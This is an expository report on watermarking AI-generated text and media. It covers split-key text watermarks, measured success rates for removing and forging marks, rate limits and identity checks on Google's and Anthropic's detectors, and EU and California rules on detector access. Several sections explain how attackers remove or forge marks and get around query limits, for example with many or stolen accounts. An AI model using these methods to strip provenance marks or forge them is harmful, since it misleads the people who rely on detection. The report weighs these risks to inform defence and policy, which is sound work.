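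### What each kind of answer adds

Milis and colleagues, of Meta and the University of Maryland, compared attackers with and without a detector. They had the open model Qwen2.5-7B answer 1,000 everyday questions in up to 400 tokens each. Removal attacks started from these answers, while forgery attacks started from human-written answers averaging 220 tokens. The detectors allowed a false positive rate of one in a thousand.

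To remove a watermark, an attacker who sees token scores can steer a rephrasing model towards words with low secret numbers, or replace the highest-scoring words first. To forge one, the attacker does the opposite. An attacker who gets only yes-or-no answers edits without knowing each word's score and stops when the answer changes.

Each cell below gives the results for attacks with no detector, with yes-or-no answers, and with token scores, in that order. Both watermarks used a single key, but the distortion figures are averages that also include their two-key versions. Distortion is 0 for an untouched text, and replacing 40% of the words blindly gives about 0.055.

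| Attack | Success, Gumbel-max | Success, green list | Distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal by rephrasing | 70.4 / 81.4 / 99.9% | 90.1 / 96.1 / 100% | 0.054 / 0.046 / 0.063 |
| Removal by editing 10% of words | 1.5 / 1.6 / 72.2% | 8.6 / 10.7 / 15.9% | 0.019 / 0.016 / 0.024 |
| Forgery by rephrasing | 0.0 / 0.6 / 20.8% | 0.4 / 1.1 / 78.6% | 0.094 / 0.094 / 0.096 |
| Forgery by editing 10% of words | 0.2 / 0.3 / 56.3% | 0.1 / 0.5 / 1.3% | 0.021 / 0.021 / 0.024 |

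Yes-or-no answers made little difference to forgery with either watermark. Token scores helped forgers with both, though word edits worked best against Gumbel-max and rephrasing worked best against the green list. Milis and colleagues conclude that a provider shouldn't release a fully transparent detector.

The yes-or-no results may understate the risk, because Milis and colleagues didn't test a sensitivity attack. In such an attack, someone could keep a text near the decision boundary and swap one word at a time to see which swaps change the detector's answer. Knowing this might make small edits to that text much more effective.

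### Publishing half the key

*Fast public-key watermarking of compressed video* (Hartung and Girod, 1997) proposed making only part of a watermark's secret pattern public, so that anyone could check that part.

Suppose the owner of the toy image watermark publishes the signs of 5,000 of its 10,000 pixels. In a marked picture, the public and private halves each score about 10,000. An attacker can erase the public half by shifting its pixels two levels against their signs, so Miller's objection to public detectors still applies to that half. Shifting them by 2.1 levels instead lowers the total to 9,500, which is the full detector's threshold, but leaves the public half at about −500 and the private half at about 10,000. A gap that large would arise by chance less than once in a million times, so it is good evidence of tampering.

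Milis and colleagues apply this reasoning to text. They start from TextSeal, which already has two keys because Gumbel-max with a single key always gives the same answer to the same prompt. TextSeal restores variety by choosing one of its keys at random before each token. Milis and colleagues publish one key and choose between the two with equal probability. The public detector uses only the published key, while the provider's private detector averages the scores from both.

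The split makes the mark harder to detect. The private detector cannot identify which key produced a token, so it has to average a useful score with a meaningless one. It needs about twice as many tokens as a single-key detector to reach the same confidence, and the public detector needs about four times as many. After 100 tokens, the private detector recognised 57.7% of the marked answers and the public one 24.6%. On complete answers, they recognised 98.3% and 91.0%.

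*TextSeal2* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) avoids much of this loss by combining the two secret numbers for each candidate into one, so that every token carries evidence of both keys. With equally varied answers, this version detected 8 to 22 percentage points more of the 100-token answers than TextSeal, depending on the model. The provider can still publish one key, which on its own detected 67% of 200-token answers. The provider could also give each organisation that checks texts its own key, though each key would detect less as the number of keys grew. Sander and colleagues didn't analyse attacks that exploit the published key, so the results below apply only to the version that switches between keys.

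### Testing for an imbalance

If nobody has tampered with a text, marked or unmarked, its public and private scores should be about equal, because the scheme favors neither key. An attacker who lowers the public score to remove the mark makes that score too low compared with the private score, and a forger makes it too high.

The test subtracts each token's private score from its public score and adds up the differences. Here is an example with five tokens.

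| Token | Public score | Private score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 1.7 | −1.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.3 | −0.8 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 2.1 | −2.0 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 1.0 | −0.4 |
| 5 | 1.1 | 0.8 | +0.3 |
| Total | 2.5 | 6.9 | −4.4 |

Without tampering, each difference was as likely to be positive as negative. Only two of the 32 possible combinations of signs for five differences give a total of −4.4 or lower: the one in the table and the one where the last difference is also negative. The probability of a total this low is 2 in 32, or about 6%, which is weak evidence of tampering. A probability below one in a thousand requires at least ten tokens, all with differences of the same sign. Real texts have far too many combinations to list, so the program tries 50,000 at random.

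The provider first runs the private detector. If the detector finds the mark, the provider tests whether the public score is suspiciously high, which would suggest forgery. If not, the provider tests whether the score is suspiciously low, which would suggest removal. An unmarked text that no one has tampered with can fail either step, so about two in a thousand get flagged. A genuine marked text has about a one in a thousand chance of looking forged.

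### What the test catches

The table shows how often attacks on the split-key watermark succeeded. "Steered" attacks use the public key's token scores, and "blind" attacks use no detector. The last column counts attacks that got past both the private detector and the imbalance test.

| Attack | Distortion | Fools public detector | Fools private detector | Gets past both private tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
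| Removal, blind rephrasing | 0.052 | 92.3% | 82.0% | 81.7% |
| Removal, steered rephrasing | 0.066 | 100% | 100% | 63.4% |
| Removal, 10% of words, blind | 0.019 | 31.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Removal, 10% of words, steered | 0.025 | 99.8% | 79.3% | 32.4% |
| Removal, 20% of words, blind | 0.032 | 62.5% | 26.9% | 26.9% |
| Removal, 20% of words, steered | 0.046 | 99.9% | 99.2% | 2.9% |
| Forgery, steered rephrasing | 0.093 | 95.4% | 75.4% | 20.4% |
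| Forgery, 10% of words, steered | 0.032 | 56.3% | 22.8% | 18.4% |
| Forgery, 20% of words, steered | 0.056 | 99.3% | 84.9% | 18.8% |

The public key helps an attacker who wants to remove the watermark by changing only a few words. An attacker who edits 20% of the words does much better without the key, because edits guided by it leave an obvious imbalance. The key always helps forgers, who have almost no chance without it. About a fifth of the forgeries in the table passed both tests.

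In one successful forgery, the attacker changed about 5% of the words in somebody's explanation of why players disliked a video game. By chance, the original text already had a combined score on the two keys that only three in a thousand unmarked texts reach. A small change was therefore enough, and the resulting imbalance had a probability of 0.8%, too high to trigger the alarm.

Yes-or-no answers from the public detector can mislead an attacker into stopping too early. In one test, the attacker replaced words blindly until the public detector returned no, with a limit of 40% of the words. This fooled the public detector 99.1% of the time but the private detector only 10.4% of the time, because the attacker stopped as soon as the weaker public detector stopped detecting the watermark. Making three times as many edits raised the success rate against the private detector to about 68%, still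 below the 75% expected from ignoring the public detector and making every edit allowed.

### Attackers who know about the test

A careful attacker can avoid creating a large imbalance. Milis and colleagues modelled such an attacker, who sees the public detector's p-value, the probability that an unmarked text would score at least as high. The public detector returns yes when the p-value is below 0.001. A forger might stop at 0.00001, which is low enough that the private detector may also return yes.

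This forger got past both private tests 44.7% of the time when editing up to 20% of the words, compared with 18.8% for one who pushed the public score as high as possible. The first forger also caused less distortion (0.046 compared with 0.056). The 44.7% rate is the defence's worst result against forgery in the main experiments.

A careful attacker who rephrased the text removed the watermark 94.9% of the time, with a distortion of 0.053. Blind rephrasing succeeded about 81% of the time at the same distortion, and 93.3% of the time when the attacker rewrote more freely, which raised the distortion to 0.060. The public key therefore mainly helped the attacker keep more of the original wording. With word edits, the careful attacker succeeded 30.7% of the time, compared with about a quarter of the time for a blind attacker, and caused half as much distortion.

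Blind rephrasing weakens both halves equally, so it leaves no imbalance. An attacker can make it more effective just by choosing a different model to do the rephrasing. When Milis and colleagues used Google's Gemma instead of a smaller model from the same family as the one that wrote the text, blind rephrasing removed 99.1% of the marks, at a distortion of 0.079.

One attempt to make blind rephrasing detectable had the public key depend on the previous ten tokens instead of three. Edits then damage the public half of the watermark faster than the private half, which creates an imbalance that a test can detect. But losing the public half also weakened the private detector, and the imbalance test didn't make up for this. With about 300 tokens of moderately rephrased text, 89.5% of removal attempts succeeded, compared with 75.2% when both keys used three tokens.

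The test also misses forgers who learn the watermark from a large collection of marked texts, since those texts contain both halves. This method forged most texts without creating an imbalance when the secret numbers depended on only two preceding tokens, but succeeded at most 3% of the time when they depended on three.

### How far the risk is bounded

Milis and colleagues conclude that publishing a detector creates a "real but bounded" risk for the provider, and that detection could therefore be public. Three of the five researchers had also worked on TextSeal.

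Their argument about removal depends on blind rephrasing already working well. *MarkSec* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) offers some support. It compared removal attacks that use no detector, counting a success only if an automatic judge accepted the quality of the text. On a collection of web texts, asking a language model to rewrite the passage had the highest average success rate. A more targeted attack removed more marks but did worse once quality was counted. However, Harel-Canada and colleagues had much less success with blind attacks on other watermarks.

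Blind removal also succeeds less often on longer texts, which contain more evidence of the watermark. Most of the experiments used answers of about 360 tokens. When Milis and colleagues scored larger amounts of moderately rephrased text together, blind removal succeeded 75.2% of the time with about 300 tokens, 10.3% with 1,500 and 0.2% with 3,000. A heavier rewrite still succeeded 14.8% of the time at 3,000 tokens. A 2,000-word student essay has nearly 3,000 tokens. For texts of that length, blind rephrasing may fail often enough to make a public detector much more valuable to an attacker, but the experiments don't measure how much the detector would help.

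Forgery is a different problem because the people a forger wants to deceive have only the public detector. Steered edits to 20% of the words fooled it 99.3% of the time. The provider can run the private tests and announce that the text is a forgery, but everyone else has to trust the provider or get access to the private detector through a trusted organisation. Signature-based text marks would let anyone check such a claim, but they are much easier to erase.

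The provider can avoid most of this by offering only yes-or-no answers, which barely helped forgers in these experiments. Milis and colleagues expect a realistic public service to work this way, perhaps with query limits or the random answers near the threshold that Linnartz and van Dijk proposed for images. But Milis and colleagues also want to let other platforms build the public detector into their own systems. A platform that runs the detector itself needs the public key, and anyone with that key can calculate the token scores.

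The comparison with blind attacks may also differ for images. In Gesny and Giboulot's tests, redrawing a picture without access to the detector changed its pixels far more than removing a neural mark with full access did. If an attacker needs to keep the picture almost unchanged, access to the detector helps far more than it did for rephrasing a short text.

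## How Google and Anthropic control access to their detectors

Google now runs a public detector much like the one Milis and colleagues expected. It gives short answers and has a daily limit, but it checks pictures, video and sound instead of text. Anthropic watermarks the text its Claude models write and lets only organisations it has approved use the detector.

### Google's portal

SynthID is a family of watermarks from Google DeepMind. In May 2025, Pushmeet Kohli's *SynthID Detector* announced a website for checking media for these watermarks, with a waiting list for journalists, media professionals and researchers. Google's *SynthID Detector & Backstory onboarding form*, last updated in June 2026, required testers to be working journalists or professional fact-checkers. They had to apply from an employer's email address, so Google could confirm their job, and link that address to a Google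 account "for security reasons".

Google opened the portal to everyone on 7 October 2026, the date of its announcement, *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally* (Kohli, 2026). *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026) gives 6 October, citing TechCrunch. *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* (Simons, 2026) reports that, according to a Google representative, people must log in with a Google, Apple or OpenAI account to check files. *Google's SynthID AI Detector is Now Freely Available to Everyone* (gen-ai.news, 2026) says nobody needs a Google account, which is true because an Apple or OpenAI account also works.

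According to Rijo's summary of the portal's terms and FAQ, users have a daily limit and may not use software to check files in bulk. Rijo also reports that Google deletes each upload after returning the result, but keeps a fingerprint of the file for 24 hours. As an example of how low a daily limit can be, Google's chatbot, the Gemini app, has allowed about ten checks each for images, videos and audio in any 24 hours, according to Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*.

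For an image, the portal returns either "detected" or "not detected". For video and audio, it also shows which segments carry the watermark. The report on gen-ai.news also mentions a confidence level, but Rijo found only the two results in the FAQ.

### Anthropic's approved organisations

In *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), Anthropic announced in August that future Claude models would mark their text with a version of SynthID-Text, DeepMind's text watermarking method, and that a detection API would follow soon. By 2 September the API was open to regulators, media outlets and researchers, according to Renascence's *Anthropic opens Claude AI text detection to regulators, media, fact-checkers, and others* (2026).

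In early December Anthropic still called this a private preview. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* also lists law enforcement, fact-checkers, educational organisations and EU civil society groups as eligible. Some businesses can use the detector too, if they need to check their own Claude output to meet legal duties. Others can register their interest through a form, and Anthropic plans to widen access "over time".

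Anthropic gives the EU's transparency code as its reason for this list. Google has also signed the code, as Massin (2026) announced in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*. Anthropic doesn't mention query attacks, but its rules for files suggest that access depends heavily on whether a check uses a secret. When Claude creates a picture, it attaches a signed note under the C2PA standard, and anyone can check for it with the free tool at Anthropic's *Check if a file was made with Claude*. The tool needs only a public key, so repeated queries can't help anyone forge the signature.

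### What a daily limit can stop

If an attack needs *Q* queries, each account may make *q* a day, and the attacker has *m* accounts, the attack takes:

*Q* / (*q* × *m*) days

The table shows how many days one account would need (account-days), first under the Gemini app's limit and then under a more generous one.

| Attack | Queries | Account-days at 10 a day | Account-days at 100 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
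| Edit until the first no | 10 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Erase a neural mark from one picture, within Gesny and Giboulot's query limit | 2,000 | 200 | 20 |
| Learn every sign of the toy watermark | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Westfeld's near-perfect removal from one picture | 100,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Recover the secret rotation in Lee and Chang's attack | 270 million | 27 million | 2.7 million |

These attacks were aimed at other watermarks, and SynthID could need more queries or fewer.

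If each account can make 100 queries a day, recovering the rotation within 90 days would take 30,000 accounts. The attack would also be hard to hide, because it would add three million queries a day to the roughly one million verification requests that Google reports, according to Rijo. An attack that needs 2,000 queries would add only 0.2% to one day's traffic, and 20 accounts could finish it in a day.

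No practical daily limit stops someone who checks a marked file only to learn when to stop editing it. Ten checks fit within one day's allowance in the Gemini app, and a journalist checking the photographs in a single story might make as many. Daily limits therefore protect a well-designed key much better than any one marked file. Milis and colleagues found, however, that the attacker gains little from these checks, at least for short texts.

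An identity check makes each extra account harder to get. Almost anyone can open a few email accounts, but posing as 30,000 news organisations would be close to impossible. The check also gives the provider someone to hold responsible, since a newspaper caught attacking the detector could lose its access and its reputation. Approved organisations still need a query limit, because without one a single careless or dishonest employee could send all 270 million queries through one account.

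The ban on bulk checking, by contrast, is a rule in a contract. It gives Google grounds to close an account, but someone must first notice that software is running the checks. Businesses with a legitimate need for automatic checks can use a content detection API on Google Cloud, which daily.dev describes. A business customer would normally have a billing account, which is harder to create in large numbers.

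### Waiting for answers

The formula assumes that all the accounts can query the detector at the same time. This is possible in a batched attack, because no query depends on an earlier answer. An adaptive attack with *R* rounds takes at least *R* × *t*, where *t* is the time each answer takes, no matter how many accounts the attacker has.

If a detector answers in five seconds, an attack that needs 2,000 rounds of queries, one after another, takes less than three hours, and the attacker can switch to a new account whenever one reaches its limit. If the service delayed every answer by an hour, the same attack would take 83 days. The delay would add only an hour to an attack that sends all its queries in one batch, and about 13 hours to the attack on the toy watermark, which makes a dozen adaptive queries and then sends one large batch. A regulator could probably accept an hour's delay, but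 it would be too long for a reporter checking a picture on election night.

Batch attacks are also harder to disrupt. If the provider bans 1% of the accounts in a large statistical attack, the attacker needs to send about 1% more queries. A few misleading answers add a little noise. In a halving search, one misleading answer sends every later step to the wrong part of the line, and the attacker may have to start again.

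### How much an answer gives away

An answer of "detected" or "not detected" gives at most one bit of information. A screenshot in GadgetBond's *Google opens SynthID Detector to everyone* (2026) shows a positive answer that also names Google AI as the source. The name is useful to a reader but gives an attacker little information, because whoever made the file already knows which company's model they used.

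The segment results for video and audio reveal more. The Gemini app lets a user submit three hours of audio a day. If a detector judged every ten seconds separately, ten uploads totaling three hours could return 1,080 results. An attacker could make a different change in each segment and test them all together, so a limit on the number of uploads would still allow far more queries than uploads. A provider that reports on segments also has to limit total length and choose fairly long segments.

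Google seems to have made its detector's results for images less detailed. Simons recalls that the company earlier described a detector that highlights the marked parts of an image or video, but according to the FAQ, users now get only a single result for an image. A map of the marked areas would show an attacker where to concentrate their changes. But an honest user who uploads a real photograph with an AI-generated face pasted into it would also want that map. If the detector returns only "detected", that user could dismiss the whole picture.

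Anthropic says its method estimates the likelihood that Claude was involved in writing a text. If the API returns this estimate, approved organisations receive a score for the whole text. Milis and colleagues found that such a score is nearly as useful to an attacker as a score for every word. Fact-checkers have good reason to want the score, because weak evidence from a short passage should count less than strong evidence from a long one. But a provider that gives more detailed answers has to rely more on its choice of users.

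### Recognising repeated uploads

The fingerprints Google keeps for 24 hours could help it recognise an attack, if it uses them for that purpose, but how much they help depends on their type. An ordinary file hash changes completely when one pixel changes, so it identifies only exact copies. A perceptual fingerprint stays nearly the same after small edits, so it could link all the variants an attacker submits, even from different accounts.

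A strict version of this check would be a powerful defence. If the service refused any picture that resembled another upload from the past 24 hours, an attacker could test only one variant a day, even with many accounts, and 2,000 queries would take five and a half years.

Honest people also upload near-copies. When a suspicious picture spreads online, thousands of them may check it on the same day, each with a slightly different crop or level of compression. A service that refused near-copies would fail for the pictures people most wanted to check. It could instead repeat its first answer, but then the first upload would determine everyone else's result. Someone spreading a fake could first submit a version without the mark, and people who checked the original would get "not detected" until the stored answer expired.

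A gentler rule would count near-copies per account and slow down anyone who submits many versions of one picture. This would catch careless attackers and leave most of the public alone, but an attacker with 200 accounts could evade it by making ten queries from each. Fairoze and colleagues showed that the fingerprints can also fail, at least if the attacker has the network that computes them.

For a watermark in starting noise, comparing the detector's estimates of that noise works better than comparing the pictures. In Lee and Chang's attack, the noise needed to flip 26% of the signs is about as strong as the original starting noise, so two of the attacker's copies may look quite different. Their starting noise would still have a cosine similarity of about 0.47, compared with roughly 0.01 for unrelated pictures. Errors in running the model backwards would lower the first figure, but the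 gap is large. A provider would have to store the noise estimates and compare them across accounts.

After an attack, the provider can also use logs to find out which accounts took part and how much the attackers could have learned. It can then change the key, but this protects only new content, because the detector still needs the old key to recognise files already in circulation. Google had marked more than 100 billion images and videos by May 2026, according to Rijo.

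Deciding how long to keep the logs is difficult. If they are kept for only 24 hours, someone who makes ten queries a day for 200 days would not stand out, unless the provider kept a longer history of each account's activity. But a journalist checking an unpublished photograph from a confidential source has reason to prefer a service that deletes uploads quickly.

### Ways around the controls

Per-account limits work only if accounts are hard to get. One person can hold several accounts with Google, Apple and OpenAI, much as Westfeld used several internet addresses in the BOWS contest. Criminals can also steal accounts, and the 2,000-query attack would need only twenty accounts.

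Approved organisations can weaken the controls without meaning to. Suppose a university has access to Anthropic's detector and builds a web page where students can check their essays. Every student, and anyone who borrows a student's password, could then query the detector through one trusted account. Anthropic would see traffic that looked like heavy use by the university. The university would need its own query limits and logs, and its contract with Anthropic would have to require them.

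An attacker may also be able to combine several official services. Google offers SynthID checks in the portal, the Gemini app and Chrome. If each service has a separate query limit, a person's real allowance is the sum of those limits. Simons notes that the portal and OpenAI's own website both check for OpenAI's marks, so a limit on those checks would have to cover both companies.

These limits don't restrict someone who has a copy of the detector, because no server counts their attempts. Running the detector on their own machines may let partners avoid sharing private files, but each copy could leak. An API gives partners the detector's results without giving them a copy of the program.

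Attackers can also build an imitation detector without querying the official one. Anyone with access to an image generator can collect marked pictures, gather unmarked ones and train a network to tell them apart. Gunn and colleagues did this successfully for every watermark they tried except their own. An imitation that recognises a mark may not help attackers remove it, because changes that fool the imitation may not fool the official detector. For text, Milis and colleagues found that forgers could learn some watermarks from a large collection of marked writing. Limiting access to a detector doesn't prevent either method.

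### Honest users who are shut out

The two companies exclude different people. Simons complains that nobody can use Google's portal without an account from a big technology company, and argues that firms should make checking as easy as possible. The portal also launched only in English, according to *Google's AI content detector now available to the public* (Kitson, 2026). These barriers matter, but far more people can get past them than can join Anthropic's list.

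Stellman (2026) notes in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* that most people cannot test for Claude's mark. A student accused of cheating can't apply for access to the detector, although their school can, as an educational organisation. Anthropic warns that a positive result does not show who wrote a text, because Claude may have translated or heavily edited somebody else's work. To show that this had happened, the student would need to ask their accuser to run earlier drafts through the detector.

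People without access may turn to commercial AI detectors such as Pangram. Anthropic explains that these programs don't have its key and look for habits of phrasing instead. So restricting the watermark detector doesn't stop teachers and employers from testing text, but it may lead them to rely on less direct evidence.

Limits also make it harder for outsiders to measure how often a detector is wrong. In an October 2025 paper on SynthID-Image, DeepMind reported that a version for partners detected 99.72% of marks under the worst image transformations, with a false positive rate of 0.1%. Rijo points out that this result came from Google's own testing and doesn't describe the portal. To show with 95% confidence that the portal's false positive rate is below 0.1%, an independent researcher would have to check about 3,000 unmarked pictures without a false alarm. At ten checks a day, that would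 take 300 days, and the terms forbid automating the checks. Google could give researchers a higher limit at little risk if they and Google chose the test pictures together in advance, because an attacker needs to choose their own pictures.

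## What the EU code and California law require of detectors

Since August 2026, laws in the EU and California have limited how far a company can restrict access to its detector. In the EU, Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires providers of AI systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark their output in a machine-readable form and make it detectable as artificial. Their methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as technically feasible. The article doesn't specify who must be able to use a detector, or how often.

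The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, by Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, supplies that detail for companies that sign it. The EU's AI Office appointed the six experts who led the drafting, and the code came out on 10 June 2026. According to a European Commission guide with the same title, signing is voluntary and adds no duties beyond the AI Act, but gives companies a simpler way to show that they comply. Companies that don't sign have to show this by other means.

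Article 50(2) has applied since 2 August 2026 to new systems, and since 2 December to systems on the market before August. Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to make their watermark detectors work with each other.

### The access rules by number

The code separates commitments that regulators will monitor from measures that it only encourages. These are the ones that affect access to detectors.

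| Rule | What signatories must or may do |
|---|---|
| 2.1.1 | Must offer detection free of charge, through a public specification, a program or an online service |
| 2.1.1 | Must give authorities, media, fact-checkers, researchers, educational institutions and civil society free access with no restriction on volume |
| 2.1.2 | Must let the general public use the detector if the public may encounter the content |
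| 2.1.2 | May restrict detectors for text watermarks to verified experts, for a limited time |
| 2.1.3(e) | Must delete submissions straight after checking them, but may briefly keep minimal data, such as traffic logs, for security |
| 2.1.3(h) | Must protect access where uncontrolled use may compromise the security of the mark |
| 2.1.4 | Must still recognise old content after replacing a detector |
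| 3.3 | Should consider rate limits and other standard security practices (encouraged only) |
| 3.4(c) | Must connect their watermark detectors to a common system by 2 February 2027 |

For pictures, video and audio, signatories normally have to use both a signed note in the file's metadata and an invisible watermark. Which of the three forms of detector in 2.1.1 is suitable depends on the mark. A company can safely publish a specification for checking the signed note, because the check needs only a public key. Publishing a program that detects a secret-key watermark would give attackers white-box access, so 2.1.3(h) in practice pushes companies towards an online service. The code also encourages research on public detectors that people can run on their own devices. For images, Fairoze and colleagues found that nobody can yet build one that resists both removal and forgery.

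Under rule 2.1.4, a company that changes its key after an attack must still recognise old content, so a forger who has learned the old key can keep using it.

### Users without a cap

The promise of unrestricted volume in 2.1.1 can be read in two ways. It follows a passage that lets companies with fewer than a million monthly users charge people who make unusually many requests, if the detector is expensive to run. On a narrow reading, the promise means only that a company can't start charging a newspaper. But the wording, "without any restriction on the volume of requests", would also rule out a daily cap. On that reading, a service with a daily limit, such as Google's portal, would need a second free route for journalists and researchers.

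A company might reconcile the promise with rule 3.3 by limiting the speed of queries instead of their number. At one query per second, a fact-checker could still check 86,400 files a day, while the 270 million queries in Lee and Chang's attack would take more than eight years. But the 2,000 queries that erased neural image marks in Gesny and Giboulot's tests would take only 33 minutes, and the toy watermark's 10,000 signs would take less than three hours. An account with this speed limit but no cap would therefore mainly threaten individual files and weak watermarks.

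Fees have a similar effect. If a small company charged one cent for each extra query, learning the toy watermark would cost about $100 and recovering Lee and Chang's rotation $2.7 million. The code requires fees to stay in proportion to running costs, so a company can't raise the price just to deter attackers, and larger companies can't charge at all.

The uncapped group also includes people whose job is to attack watermarks. The code encourages companies to hire independent experts to do this, but an expert with unlimited queries could expose a key that protects millions of files. A company could give these experts a separate detector with a key used only for such experiments. They could then measure how many queries an attack needs without weakening the real watermark, as contestants did in the BOWS contests. They would still need the real detector to measure its error rates.

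### Spotting attackers without keeping their uploads

Under rule 2.1.3, a company can't keep an exact copy of anything people submit. This protects journalists' sources, but it also removes evidence of an attack. A company can still do some monitoring with very little data. For instance, it can count how often each account submits a file that scores close to the detector's threshold, and delete the files.

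Recognising that one picture is a mixture of two others takes more work, because the program has to compare them. A company could do this without keeping the pictures by multiplying each one by a fixed table of random numbers and storing the result, a summary of, say, 500 values. If one picture is an equal mix of two others, its summary is an equal mix of their summaries, apart from rounding. Tondi and colleagues' tests would then work on the summaries, though probably less well than on whole pictures.

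The code doesn't settle whether such a summary counts as "minimal data". Anyone who had both the table and the photograph could calculate the photograph's summary and find out which account had submitted it, which could expose a source, even though nobody could rebuild a detailed photograph from 500 numbers. Google's fingerprints raise the same question, although keeping them for only 24 hours reduces the danger.

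Another privacy measure in 2.1.3 could make attacks easier. The code encourages companies to let people upload data derived from a file instead of the file itself, as long as the data doesn't reveal what the file shows. An attacker could then invent the derived data without making a picture. If a service accepted lists of starting noise, for example, someone using Lee and Chang's attack wouldn't have to generate a picture for every query. The service also couldn't follow Craver's advice to reject absurd pictures, because it would never receive any.

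### Queries that arrive through somebody else

People who find a suspicious picture usually don't know which company's model made it, so they don't know which detector to use. Signatories can solve this in several ways under rule 3.4(c), such as providing a standard connection that lets another service send a file to the relevant detectors and collect the results.

This makes it harder to limit each person's queries. Suppose five fact-checking websites pass files to the same detector, and each allows visitors ten checks a day. One visitor can then make 50 checks a day, while the company that runs the detector sees only that five partners are sending many queries. If it counts those partners as fact-checkers under 2.1.1, it may not be able to cap their queries either. The partners could send the company a code for each visitor, the same on all five sites, so that it could add up each person's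 queries. But the company could then also track what that person checks.

A second option is a signpost, a mark that anyone can read and that identifies which company's detector to use. People then send their queries to that company, which can limit them. But anyone who can read the signpost can probably also erase or copy it. If it is erased, the main watermark remains, but a reader would have to try every company's detector to find it. A forged signpost directs readers to the wrong detector, which returns a negative result.

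A group of companies can also run a shared detector. This puts all the limits and logs in one place, so an attacker can't gain extra queries by switching between services. If the operator holds every member's key, though, a single break-in could expose all the keys. The code requires any of these solutions to include safeguards against misuse and to avoid making other watermarks less robust, but it doesn't specify how.

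### Why text detectors may stay closed

The code lets companies restrict text detectors on the grounds that text watermarks are less reliable and robust, so a detector may give misleading results. It does not mention query attacks here. Companies have to watermark text of 200 tokens or more, about 150 words. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026), Bontcheva, one of the code's chairs, said this threshold came from discussions with major providers. Detection at that length can be poor, and Sander and colleagues' one-key detector missed about a third of marked answers.

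The restriction does little against attackers because it admits experts for their ability to interpret a doubtful result, which has no bearing on whether one of them might misuse the detector. The experts who must have access to a text detector are almost the same groups that 2.1.1 exempts from volume limits. Companies can still add "appropriate access controls and safeguards", such as checking who applies.

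The restriction also lasts only until more reliable and robust methods become standard. But a better watermark could make a public detector more useful to attackers, because they would have more reason to use its answers if marks survived blind rephrasing. Once the restriction ended, a company would have to rely on 2.1.3(h), which supports login checks and rate limits but doesn't clearly allow it to exclude the public.

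A company might also argue that its mark isn't robust yet. Under Measure 3.3, robustness includes resisting deliberate removal and copying, so a mark that attackers could strip with a public detector arguably isn't robust. Accepting this argument would let companies keep a detector closed indefinitely because opening it would be risky, which would be hard to reconcile with a temporary exception.

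### California's verification tool

California enacted its AI Transparency Act (SB 942) in 2024. A second bill, AB 853, delayed the act's start from 1 January to 2 August 2026 (Orrick, *California delays its AI Transparency Act and passes new content laws*, 2025). A third, SB 1000, rewrote much of the act with immediate effect on 30 September 2026. CalMatters (2026) publishes the bill's text.

The act now applies to anyone who produces a generative AI system publicly accessible in California. Until September, it covered only systems with more than a million monthly visitors or users. Systems designed mainly as assistive technology, such as synthetic voices for people who can't speak, are exempt until 2029. A company that breaks the rules is liable for $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation.

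Each company must provide a free, public "disclosure verification tool" for images, video and audio. The tool must accept uploaded files or web addresses, and other programs must be able to use it through an API or similar technology. A company can also direct people to a suitable tool run by someone else. The act doesn't require a detector for text, so it leaves Anthropic free to restrict the detector for Claude's writing.

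SB 1000 also changed the permitted limits on access. The original wording, in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024), allowed reasonable limits only against demonstrable risks to the company's generative AI system. An attack on a watermark doesn't obviously threaten the image generator, so the original wording was a weak basis for limiting queries. Companies may now also impose reasonable limits "to prevent misuse of the tool for malicious purposes", which lets them act before an attack happens. Using the tool to remove or forge watermarks seems a clear example of misuse, although the act doesn't define the term.

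The tool must return more than a yes or no. As far as technically feasible, companies must include a hidden disclosure in their content with their name, the system's version, the date and time, and a unique identifier. The tool must show any of this information it finds that can't reasonably identify a user. This could help an attacker if the information is in the watermark. A detector that returned the 256 raw bits of a VideoSeal mark, errors included, would show which bits each small change to the content had flipped. A company can prevent this by correcting the errors first and returning the information only if it is complete. The watermark can also hold just a link to a permanent web page with the details.

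### Limiting people without identifying them

The act is stricter about the personal data that query limits depend on. A company may not collect, use or keep personal information from the tool's users or their files "beyond what is strictly necessary to comply with this chapter". It also may not require people to provide more personal information than is strictly necessary before they use the tool. California law treats account names and internet addresses as personal information.

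The EU code expressly lets companies keep some data to prevent abuse, but the California act has no such exception. A company could argue that it needs account records to enforce the query limits the act allows, but the act doesn't require those limits. A better argument is that the hidden disclosure must be "extraordinarily difficult to remove", and a company can't achieve this if attackers can query its detector anonymously and without limit. The same arguments would apply to a compulsory login, like the one on Google's portal.

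Legislators knew about the general problem. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California AI Transparency Act* (2026) quotes the bill's author, Senator Josh Becker, who wrote that some marking methods can't yet withstand "adversarial exploitation". It also includes an objection from TechNet, a technology industry group, that the bill restricted the limited operational data that companies need to maintain and improve their tools, but the final version kept the restriction.

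| | EU code | California act |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Voluntary way to meet a binding law | Binding |
| Content | Images, video, audio and text | Images, video and audio |
| Limits on access | Protection required where open access could compromise the mark | Reasonable limits against security risks and malicious misuse |
| Users with unrestricted volume | Authorities, media, researchers and others | None |
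| Data for catching attackers | Minimal data for a limited period | No express exception for personal information |

In the California Senate's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1*, the chairs of the working group behind the EU's detection rules called those rules and California's aligned. They said this before SB 1000, and the two sets of rules differ considerably on query attacks. Under the EU rules, a company can keep records to catch attackers but may have to give some users unlimited queries. California lets a company limit anyone's queries, but the company's right to keep the records it needs to enforce those limits is less certain.

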